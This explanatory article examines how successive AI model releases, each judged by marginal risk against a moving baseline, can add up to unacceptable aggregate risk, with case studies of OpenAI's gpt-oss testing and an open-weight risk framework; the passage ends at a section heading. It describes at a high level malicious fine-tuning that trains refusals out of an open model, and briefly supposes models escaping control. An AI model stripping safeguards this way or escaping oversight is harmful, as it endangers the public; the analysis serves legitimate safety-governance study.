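# Incremental risk across AI model releases: how individually acceptable releases can add up to unacceptable risk

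## How small increases in risk add up

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models, test each new model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Someone then has to decide whether the test scores are acceptable. A common way to decide is to ask how much risk the new model adds. If people can already get the same help from a search engine or last year's model, the release seems to add little, and the developer goes ahead.

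Whether a release's added risk seems acceptable depends on what the developer compares the model with. If the comparison includes every model already on the market, each release raises the baseline for the next one. A long series of releases can then be approved, each for a sensible reason, while the total risk rises past a level that nobody would have accepted at the start. The problem is mostly that small increases add up, and similar problems arose earlier in industries that approve products or changes one at a time.

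### Marginal, absolute and aggregate risk

The added risk is usually called marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines it as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, the situation the developer measures against. If the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 2% without a new model and 2.4% with it, the model's marginal risk is 0.4 percentage points.

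Absolute risk is the whole risk a model poses, with no baseline subtracted. Suppose a terrorist uses model B to plan an attack, and model A would have worked just as well. The attack counts towards B's absolute risk, but not towards its marginal risk if A is in the baseline. Aggregate risk is the total risk from all available models and all developers, and it is the risk the public faces.

Risk can be measured as the chance of a catastrophe or as expected harm, which accounts for how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for limits that would apply across companies, uses expected harm. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it separates the harm expected without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible. Increases in risk add up by the same arithmetic under either measure.

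Williams and colleagues list several baselines that AI developers and evaluators use. One is how well a person does the same task. Another is the state of the world at a past date, such as the models and tools available in 2023. Others are the developer's own previous model and a rival's model. The UK's AI Security Institute used the previous model as its baseline when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

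For accumulation, it matters whether the baseline is fixed or moving. A past date is a fixed baseline. The developer's previous model and the rival's latest model are moving baselines because both change with every release. Human performance is a fairly steady baseline if people work with textbooks and a search engine, but if they may use current chatbots, it changes as the chatbots do.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the baseline can also be hypothetical, as when one compares releasing a model for anyone to download with releasing it only through a controlled online service. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the question of whether a company's estimate should account for models it expects its rivals to release. If so, each company could behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

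Some dangers have hardly any baseline against which to measure added risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and past cases to estimate the risk of a crime or attack without language models, then estimates how much the models add. This method does not transfer neatly to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. That risk is zero without AI, so the marginal risk measured from that baseline is the whole risk.

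### Why developers measure differences

Absolute risk is very hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence to reason from, according to Williams and colleagues. Some older industries do set limits on absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, cites the US aviation rule that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. Frontier AI has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate such figures. Its developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as misuse filters, access limits and protection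 against theft. Capability is a proxy for risk that leaves out factors such as how many people want to misuse the model.

Comparisons avoid part of this difficulty because some of the unknowns cancel out. Suppose the yearly risk of a certain attack equals the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Nobody knows the number of attempts, but researchers don't need it to test how much a chatbot helps. They can give one group of volunteers a chatbot and another group only the internet, set both a harmless stand-in task, and measure how much better the first group does. This improvement is called uplift. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises early experiments of this kind, which found that people with internet access alone obtained information relevant to biological weapons at rates similar to those of people who also had a 2023 chatbot.

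The same reasoning applies well outside catastrophic risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system when the right answers arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become known. In such cases, comparing the new system with the old one is more practical than working out how often each is wrong.

The 2025 safety report also treats attention to marginal risk as a way to keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. Blocking a model because it explains something found in any library would be a loss to its users and protect nobody.

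But comparing a new model with the last one gives only the relative increase in risk. If a test shows that volunteers succeed 10% more often with the new model, one still needs the number of attempts to convert that ratio into points of yearly risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for this reason that limits should state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A developer may be confident that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one without knowing how many points of yearly risk it adds.

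### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

Let R0 be the aggregate risk at the start, and let d be the most that any one release may add. With a moving baseline, the developer compares the first model with R0, so the risk afterwards can be as high as R0 + d. That becomes the baseline for the second model, which may take the risk to R0 + 2d. After n releases the rule permits

R0 + nd.

Nothing in the rule limits n, so nothing in it limits the total. (A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the formula suits small chances or expected harm. For independent chances the exact expression is 1 − (1 − R0)(1 − d)ⁿ, which creeps towards certainty instead of passing it.)

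Under a fixed baseline, the developer instead compares the combined risk of each new model and all earlier ones with R0. That combined risk may never exceed R0 + D, where D is the total allowance. If each release adds the same amount of risk x, the maximum number of releases that can pass is D/x, rounded down to a whole number.

In an invented example, twelve releases each add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. One rule uses a moving baseline and allows up to 0.5 points per release. The other uses a fixed baseline and allows 3 points in total.

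| Release | Added by this release | Total above the start if all go ahead | Moving baseline: at most 0.5 per release | Fixed baseline: at most 3 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | passes | passes |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | passes | passes |
| 7 | 0.4 | 2.8 | passes | passes |
| 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | passes | fails |
| 12 | 0.4 | 4.8 | passes | fails |

All twelve releases pass comfortably under the moving baseline, and together they add 4.8 points. That sum double-counts years in which two models would each have led to a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the correct figure is 1 − 0.996¹², or about 4.7 points. Under the fixed baseline, the eighth release fails with or without this correction.

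The growth is faster if the limit is a percentage of the current risk. If each release may raise the existing risk by 10%, the risk can reach R0 × 1.1ⁿ after n releases. After twelve releases it can more than triple, and the twelfth increase can be almost three times the first in points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in the overall risk. If the limit is instead a fixed number of points, the growth is at most linear, though it can still add up to an unacceptable risk.

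With the moving baseline, each verdict in the example is correct about its own release. Blocking the twelfth model would lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points and leave the other 4.4 in place. A developer that can decide only about that model, on that day, can't change the earlier risk. The mistake is to judge every release this way as a standing policy, because a policy governs the whole series, and no one was ever asked whether a total of 4.8 points was acceptable.

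The step size matters as well. European transport regulation has a rule known by its French initials as GAMAB, which means roughly "overall at least as good": a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions it as a precedent for marginal risk, and it does use a moving baseline. But its allowance is zero. Put d = 0 into the formula and the risk stays at R0 however many times one system replaces another; if each replacement is a little safer, the standard tightens. It takes a moving baseline together with a positive allowance to produce accumulation. (GAMAB also suits cases where the new train or signalling system takes the place of an old one. An AI model usually joins the others.)

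### Splitting a step

Another weakness of a per-release limit is that someone has to decide what counts as a release. Suppose a developer has a model that would add 0.8 points, which is over the 0.5 limit. The developer instead releases a halfway version, which adds 0.4 and passes. Some weeks later it releases the full model, which also passes because it adds only 0.4 to a baseline that now includes the halfway version. The public ends up with the same model and the same risk as if the full model had been released at once. The entire 4.8 points could pass the same way in ten releases of 0.48 each.

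Developers can split a large increase in risk across several releases without acting in bad faith, because they release often for ordinary commercial reasons. The more often they release, the less each model differs from the last. A company could therefore lower the marginal risk of each release simply by releasing more often, even while its capabilities advance just as fast. Limiting the increase per year instead of per release would remove the benefit of splitting, but the total risk would still grow at a steady yearly rate, without end.

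Measurement error can hide this accumulation, because evaluators cannot distinguish a small enough increase from chance. Suppose an evaluation can detect differences of 0.3 points or more, and each release adds 0.2. The developer can report in good faith that no model shows a detectable increase over its predecessor, even though fifteen releases add 3 points. If the developer compared each model with the original baseline instead, the same evaluation would detect the increase at the second release, when it reaches 0.4 points. A fixed baseline can therefore reveal a trend that a moving one hides, provided that evaluators can still reproduce the original comparison with the same tasks and with people or models from the earlier period.

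### Several developers at once

The twelve releases need not come from one company. A developer that releases three models a year takes four years to make twelve releases, while four such developers take one year. N developers working at the same pace raise the total risk N times as fast as one. If ten companies each add a point a month, each can truthfully say that it added only one point, while the total rises by ten points a month.

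Critics of marginal-risk reasoning make this point and also object on moral grounds. If a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, hardly anyone would think its conduct becomes acceptable when its director learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Yet a baseline that includes the second laboratory makes the first look like a modest addition to an existing danger. The critics also point out that frontier AI has only three to ten developers. If each accounts for an equal share of the total risk, one developer's share is between a third and a tenth, and dividing an unacceptable chance of disaster by ten does not usually make it acceptable.

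There is a good objection to dividing the risk among developers, though not to the rest of the argument. Risks from several developers overlap, so they do not simply add. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being safe enough. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and 90% of that gives an 89.28% chance of disaster. With two developers, the figures are 96% and 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Most of the risk is present with just one developer, when the chance of disaster is already 72%.

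The reply is correct, and it shows why adding up shares can mislead, but it is a weak defence of judging releases by marginal risk. A rule with a limit of 3 percentage points would allow the third developer's release even though the chance of disaster is 89%. Overlap makes each new addition look smaller as the total risk grows. Overlap also hardly matters at the low probabilities most people have in mind when they call a release acceptable. If each of three developers carries an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the third adds 0.98 percentage points, so simple addition is nearly exact.

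The independence assumption is doubtful, and it could make the estimate of total risk too high or too low. All developers use similar technology, so if one system turns out to be uncontrollable, the others probably will be too, and the chances overlap more than the calculation allows. But an additional competitor may push everyone to take more risks, or make it harder for the rest to agree to stop.

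How far risks overlap depends on the kind of harm. When one model that can help with a biological weapon is already available, a second adds no risk only if would-be attackers know about the first, can switch to it easily, and would gain no advantage from using both. The brief by Williams and colleagues rates the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely, since models with different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone. For accidents, such as those caused by a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, harm grows with the number of people who use such chatbots, so another careless product means more victims. For loss of control, the brief gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second model like it could double the probability, and if several escaped control, they might interact in unforeseen ways.

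### When the total falls

A moving baseline allows total risk to reach at most R0 + nd. Actual risk can rise more slowly, or fall, because other things change between releases.

Defences improve over time. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of phishing, fraudulent email that tricks people into giving up passwords. Filters catch such messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so existing protection already limits the risk an AI model adds. New defences can lower that risk further, and AI may help to build them. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 likewise says that greater societal resilience could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. In the twelve-release example, suppose that after the sixth model a new system for screening orders of synthetic DNA cuts the yearly risk by 1.2 points. The total increase then drops from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Ten releases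 now fit within a fixed allowance of 3 points, instead of seven. If all twelve go ahead, the yearly risk ends 3.6 points above where it started.

A developer that counts on defences to offset risk is relying on a guess about how much they will help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA screening among the measures for biological attacks and multi-factor authentication among those for cyberattacks, but finds little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harm.

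New models can also replace old ones. If a company withdraws its previous model when it releases a successor with better safeguards, aggregate risk may go down even though the successor is more capable. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A withdrawn model should also be removed from the baseline, because comparing a new release with a danger that no longer exists makes the release look safer than it is.

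Some people defend the work of safety-minded developers with the stronger claim that a careful company at the frontier improves the odds of a good outcome, and so reduces total risk on net. That may be true of a particular company, but a test showing that its new model is only a little more dangerous than a rival's does not establish the company's effect on total risk.

### How the problem got its names

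The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described broad agreement that experts should judge the risk of releasing AI openly by marginal risk, but added that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk. Otherwise, minor risks could keep adding up and eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. The report calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water because it never notices the change.

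Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline assumes a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. They argue that with post-AI baselines, every model may look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They ask developers to specify their baseline, to be more open about the factors that drive risk, and to prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it gets too high. Once the total has passed the acceptable level, refusing to release the next model only stops the risk from growing, so someone also has to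 reduce the risk from models already in use.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the industry term "risk creep" for a series of models whose marginal increases in risk are each small enough to stay under the threshold but together are significant. The Forum is an association of developers whose members at the time included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so its acknowledgement of the problem carries some weight. The report found that members' practices varied. For example, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model's risk, while Microsoft considered what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Some policies also let a company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones.

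The Frontier Model Forum, however, does not recommend a fixed baseline, for three reasons. A developer that keeps to one could fall behind if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Companies may be unable to maintain one without standards that bind the whole industry or several countries. Threats also change over time for reasons unrelated to AI, and a baseline fixed in 2023 would not reflect those changes.

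The objection about changing threats is the easiest to answer. A developer can keep the AI technology in the baseline at its 2023 level, update everything else, and estimate how dangerous today's world would be if no later model existed. A new terrorist group or a new vaccine is then included on both sides of the comparison. The developer has to imagine that world, and the estimate becomes more speculative as 2023 gets further away.

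The two objections about competition are more serious. In the example, the developer of the eighth model must stop even though its model adds no more risk than the first one did. If it stops alone while a rival goes ahead, the total rises anyway, so the developer makes a real sacrifice for a doubtful benefit. This limits what one company can achieve by itself, but small increases still add up, and if anything the objections strengthen the case for a limit that covers every developer. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem's, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. Such a commitment would keep a company from falling below its peers, but it would not stop them all from lowering their standards together, because the current standard is itself a moving baseline.

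Another practical difficulty with a fixed allowance, perhaps the greatest, is that somebody must estimate the total to know when the allowance runs out. The 3 points in the example were easy to enforce because the example supplied them. The Forum describes risk estimates for frontier AI as more qualitative than those in established fields, and where there are numbers, they often come from asking experts.

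By 2026, warnings about accumulating risk were common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a substantial total even if each one appears acceptable, and it says marginal risk is complex to estimate in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists shifting and inconsistent baselines among the field's unsolved problems and adds that benchmarking against competitors may create a false sense of safety.

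*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still recommends comparing open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models, though it acknowledges that most evaluations do not do this systematically. It would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, with the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed them and lighter measures for those well below. Under that scheme, a model with certain dangerous abilities could need an outside audit one year, while a model with the same abilities could need only a simplified evaluation a year later, because the best closed models had improved.

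## Open-weight models judged against those already available

Much of the thinking about marginal risk comes from the debate over open-weight models. In 2023 researchers showed that language models could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic and write personalised phishing emails in bulk. Critics of open release cited such dangers as a reason to keep weights private. But the studies often did not establish whether an attacker could get the same help from a search engine or from a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service.

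### What open models add

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* partly to supply this comparison. They borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and divided the analysis of any particular misuse into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of the risk exists without open models.
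3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters or laws against distributing the material.
4. Present evidence of what open models add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition, allowing for new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their view this did not make the six studies wrong, but none could show by itself that open models had increased the risk. The information about pathogens, for instance, was already on the internet. The phishing research showed that models could write the emails, but not that the emails would get past filters or that a closed model would refuse to write them. Refusal is harder than it sounds, because the text of a phishing email may be innocent and only its link malicious. (A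 company that runs a closed model can at least look for suspicious patterns across an account. Nobody can do that for a model on a criminal's own computer.)

The method doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find flaws first, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open models let people with no particular skill make images of a specific person on an ordinary laptop, and there were known victims. The researchers reached this judgment even though Photoshop had existed for decades and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000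 such images.

The favourable verdict on vulnerabilities was based on conditions in early 2024. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early expert polling suggesting that the balance may now favour attackers, at least in the short term. A finding of low marginal risk therefore needs a date, and the analysis needs to be repeated as models improve.

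*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises a companion policy brief that recommends comparing open models with closed models or with technology that existed before them. Both comparisons concern open models as a class. Comparing a developer's new open model with a rival's open model is narrower, and the result can be reassuring even if open models as a class have become much more dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues left room for other reference points, so the narrower comparison is compatible with their method, but their main examples do not support it.

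The six steps were not meant as a complete rule for release. They include no way to weigh risks against the benefits of openness, such as independent research and competition, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. They cover only known dangers, and they cannot ensure that developers coordinate with the websites and platforms where harm occurs.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open models compared with closed models and other technology. It advised against restricting the weights then available, and recommended that the government collect evidence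 and prepare to act if the risks grew. It also warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

That advice rightly avoids treating one favourable comparison as permission for every later release, but it leaves open when the government should change its mind. Zhang notes that both the NTIA and the UK's AI Security Institute recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, yet no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it, and in practice the developer decides.

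### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as released, stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The company then investigated whether an attacker could raise the model to High by training it further, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The first question measures the model against a fixed threshold, but the baseline for the second moves as other open models are released.

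*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. Earlier developers of open models often measured how frequently the released version refused dangerous requests. That is weak evidence of an open model's safety, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The OpenAI researchers did this by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. They then gave one copy extra training in biology and web search, and another extra training on hacking contests. They call this procedure malicious fine-tuning.

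The imagined attacker had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods, so few real attackers could have done as well at the time. But the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's potential, because their training data was fairly small and they used simple tools.

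For comparison they chose three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The closed comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. These were the main results for the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b:

| Compared with | Type of test | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's biology tests | one point ahead on one test, behind on the rest |
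| o3 | outside biology tests | about equal on average |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search | outside biology tests | about 3 to 5 points ahead on average |
| the three open models | OpenAI's biology tests | similar or slightly ahead on most, clearly ahead on one |
| o3 | professional-level hacking contests | 3 points behind |
| o3 | simulated attacks on a network, without hints | both scored zero |

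The one-point lead of gpt-oss over o3 should not be given much weight. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the model card reports results for the release version and shows o3 ahead on the same test, by 1.2 points according to Zhang.

Compared with human experts, the models were weaker at some relevant skills and better than most experts at others. On a test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures, every model scored below the experts' median of 42%, according to OpenAI. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model scored above 63%, while four in five individual experts scored 63% or lower. No model reached the 80% that the experts achieved by consensus.

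Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models". They acknowledged that it might add a small amount of biological capability, and reported that their findings contributed to the decision to release it. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group also concluded that the model had not reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity, even after the extra training.

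The researchers maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but left the other open models as they were. An attacker could have fine-tuned those models too, so the comparison probably erred on the side of caution by overstating the marginal risk of gpt-oss. It also understated the danger of the existing open models, and therefore the total risk.

### A baseline that moved during the assessment

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological risks, ran the outside tests and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment, so OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It cited their progress as confirmation that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

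This is a clear example of a moving baseline. Two rival releases made gpt-oss look less significant within a few weeks, although its abilities had not changed. OpenAI was right to include them if it wanted to know what its release would add on that day, since an attacker in August 2025 could already download Kimi K2. But neither rival had made gpt-oss safer, and both had increased the number of capable models that nobody could withdraw.

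OpenAI might still have released gpt-oss if the rivals had come out later. The model had also stayed below High, and a lead of a few points over R1-0528 might have seemed acceptable. The documents show that OpenAI included the new models in the comparison and that they supported the finding, but not that they decided the outcome.

Wallace and colleagues advise developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels without any one release making a clear jump. Suppose experts score 54% on a test and the best open model scores 40%. Four new open models then come out in turn, each scoring 4 points more than the last. Each is only slightly better than a model people can already download, but the fourth scores 56%, which is higher than the experts. Each 4-point gain is within the range of 3 to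 5 points that separated gpt-oss from R1-0528 on the outside tests.

Measurement error could hide such a series. The researchers report that some of the gpt-oss tests had margins of error several points wide, so a result "within noise" of a rival could still reflect a real increase of a few points.

A fixed capability threshold would stop the series of releases in the example, whatever rivals had released. OpenAI had such a threshold, called High, and this is the best answer to the charge that it judged gpt-oss only by comparison with existing models. But outsiders could not check what the threshold was. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the testing method and asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement, and later said that it had internal thresholds set in advance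 for biology. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

The fine-tuned model was only slightly below o3, so it also matters how close o3 was to the High threshold, which requires stronger safeguards. METR describes o3 as near that threshold, and o3 had beaten the expert baselines in three of four biology tests, all except the one about errors in published procedures.

The outside review improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted nine, including more robust checks on the procedure test and extra training aimed at that skill. However, the review was narrow by design. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. (METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.)

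### The releases that followed

The gap between open and closed models continued to narrow. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) put it at less than a year. Zhang reports that DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 set records for web search and browsing in January 2026. Later in 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* described an evaluation that found GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind the leading closed models in capability but far behind them in safety.

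The shorter the delay between closed and open models, the less protection a closed release provides. Suppose a company discovers that its model can help with a dangerous task and blocks such requests. If an open model gains the same ability eight months later, attackers can use that model without the block. The company's safeguards have given defenders eight months, which they may use well or badly. The company can then also correctly say that relaxing its own safeguards would add less risk than before.

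There is much less evidence about individual releases than about general capabilities. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed paper on it in *Nature* that September. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites the paper on two dangers: better reasoning makes a model more useful to someone who gets round its refusals, and further training can weaken its safeguards. Both are reasons for concern about absolute risk, but they do not measure how much risk R1 added beyond that of earlier models.

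Z.ai took a more gradual approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the framework, which Z.ai helped to write, the company first gave access to vetted security partners because of the model's potential for misuse, then offered wider access through an online service. Z.ai planned to publish the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework presents this as good practice but does not report scores or name any comparison models, so readers cannot tell whether the evaluations measured marginal risk.

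The documented chain of comparisons is therefore short. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba released models that became part of OpenAI's baseline for gpt-oss. It is unclear from these accounts whether gpt-oss then became the baseline for another developer's decision. The framework cites the gpt-oss study as an example of how to test for worst-case misuse, but does not report that anyone justified a later release by comparing it with gpt-oss. The first link shows how risk creep can happen, but the evidence does not prove that it happened across the whole series of open models.

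Following the trend on one unchanged test is also difficult, partly because developers have good reasons to change their tests. During the gpt-oss assessment, OpenAI corrected a test that had overestimated performance, moved to a newer version of a virology test, added a test on unpublished laboratory procedures, and stopped reporting easy hacking problems that no longer provided much information about risk. Each change improved the measurement of current models but made comparison with older results harder. The 3-to-5-point gap between R1-0528 and gpt-oss comes from the same set of outside tests, but it reflects both the difference between the models and the effect of training only one of them for misuse.

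To extend the comparison to late 2026, evaluators would have to give newer models, such as Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, the same tests as R1 and gpt-oss, with similar tools and similar effort put into malicious fine-tuning. Old open models make this easier because researchers can still download and test them, while a retired closed model may no longer be available to anyone outside the company.

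### When an approval cannot be undone

A developer can respond to a mistake with a closed model by adding filters, blocking accounts or withdrawing the model, but once it has released the weights, it can do little more than ask websites to stop distributing them. Suppose a developer estimates that its model adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and learns six months later that the true figure is 1 point. Withdrawing a closed model would remove most of that added risk, but if the weights are public, the risk remains until better defences or some other change reduces it.

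The mistake can also make every similar model look acceptable. Another developer with an equally capable open model may correctly estimate that releasing it would add almost no risk, since attackers can already use the first one. It can reach this conclusion even if everyone agrees that the first release was an error.

Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that people would go on misusing existing image models to make sexual imagery even if future models had strong safeguards. By late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Measures aimed at distribution can still help, and Kapoor and colleagues thought it feasible to act against both specially adapted models and the images themselves.

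The risk from a model can grow after the decision to release it, because someone may find a better way to train it or may connect it to more powerful tools. Evaluators testing a model at the time of release therefore have to anticipate methods that do not yet exist. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that ordinary users do not need to modify the model themselves, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and share the altered version with everyone.

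Irreversibility is a strong reason for caution. Wallace and colleagues explain that it also led OpenAI to put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much harm the model would add to existing technology, because the company could do little after releasing the weights. This is partly reasonable, since if safeguards on an open model will not last, the availability of equally capable alternatives may be the main thing that keeps its added harm small. But those alternatives are permanent too, and the comparison becomes more reassuring as permanent releases accumulate. The difficulty of undoing a release is therefore a better argument for a strict limit on absolute risk than for relying more on marginal risk.

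Staged release is a partial solution. While Z.ai kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private, it could still cancel their release if a security partner found a serious problem. A developer loses that option once it publishes the weights, so the earlier stages help only if they last long enough for testers to find problems and the developer is willing to cancel publication.

### Tying scrutiny to the closed frontier

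Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the November 2026 framework with Z.ai. They base the amount of testing an open model needs on how it compares with the best closed models, to concentrate effort on the few open models near the frontier without burdening thousands of ordinary ones.

The level of ability that qualifies for light testing therefore rises with the frontier. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on some scale of dangerous capability, and the frontier rises by 20 points a year. If "well below the frontier" means at least 20 points behind, an open model that scores 80 qualifies for light testing now, and one that scores 100 qualifies a year later, when the frontier is at 120. For any fixed distance, the limit for light testing rises as fast as the frontier does.

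However, the framework also sets "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. A developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, including one that receives light testing. If the red lines stay fixed, permitted capability cannot rise with the frontier indefinitely.

The two rules can still work against each other. Suppose the red line in the example is 110. After eighteen months the frontier has reached 130, and a model that scores 110 qualifies for simplified evaluation even though it has reached the red line. The framework no longer requires the more thorough tests that could reliably detect this. The permitted level has not formally risen, but dangerous models are more likely to pass.

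The red lines may not stay fixed either. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend setting thresholds based on a model's capabilities together with its likely users, the conditions of its use and society's ability to withstand harm, so a capability that is acceptable in a well-protected society can be unacceptable in a vulnerable one. This is reasonable in principle, but a developer could raise a threshold because it expects defences to improve, and find out only after an irreversible release that they have not.

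Closed models are also a problematic reference because their developers can monitor and refuse requests, which can make them much less useful to an attacker than an open model with the same underlying ability. Some closed models are not available to the public, and counting them as part of the frontier can make an open model seem unremarkable beside a system that no attacker can use. The framework partly accounts for this by stating that open models should reach a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than closed ones. The same correction would make sense when deciding how much testing an open model needs.

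Concordia AI and Z.ai ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends in capability have changed the appropriate threshold for release. They do not specify who should carry out the review, how often, or how much accumulated risk would be too much. A review could lead developers to tighten the threshold, but it could also lead them to loosen it because more capable models have become normal.

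The conflict would largely disappear if the amount of testing depended on how close a model was to a red line instead of how far it was behind the closed frontier. A model that scored 110 would then need the full evaluation in any year. But as dangerous capabilities spread to smaller and cheaper models, more developers would have to pay for full evaluations, which is the burden the framework was meant to avoid.

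## Safety rules that loosen when a rival releases a riskier model

A rival's release can affect how much testing a new model gets. Under several companies' safety policies, it can also be a reason to weaken the model's safeguards or to rate the model as less dangerous. OpenAI has the most detailed rule of this kind.

### What OpenAI's clause allows

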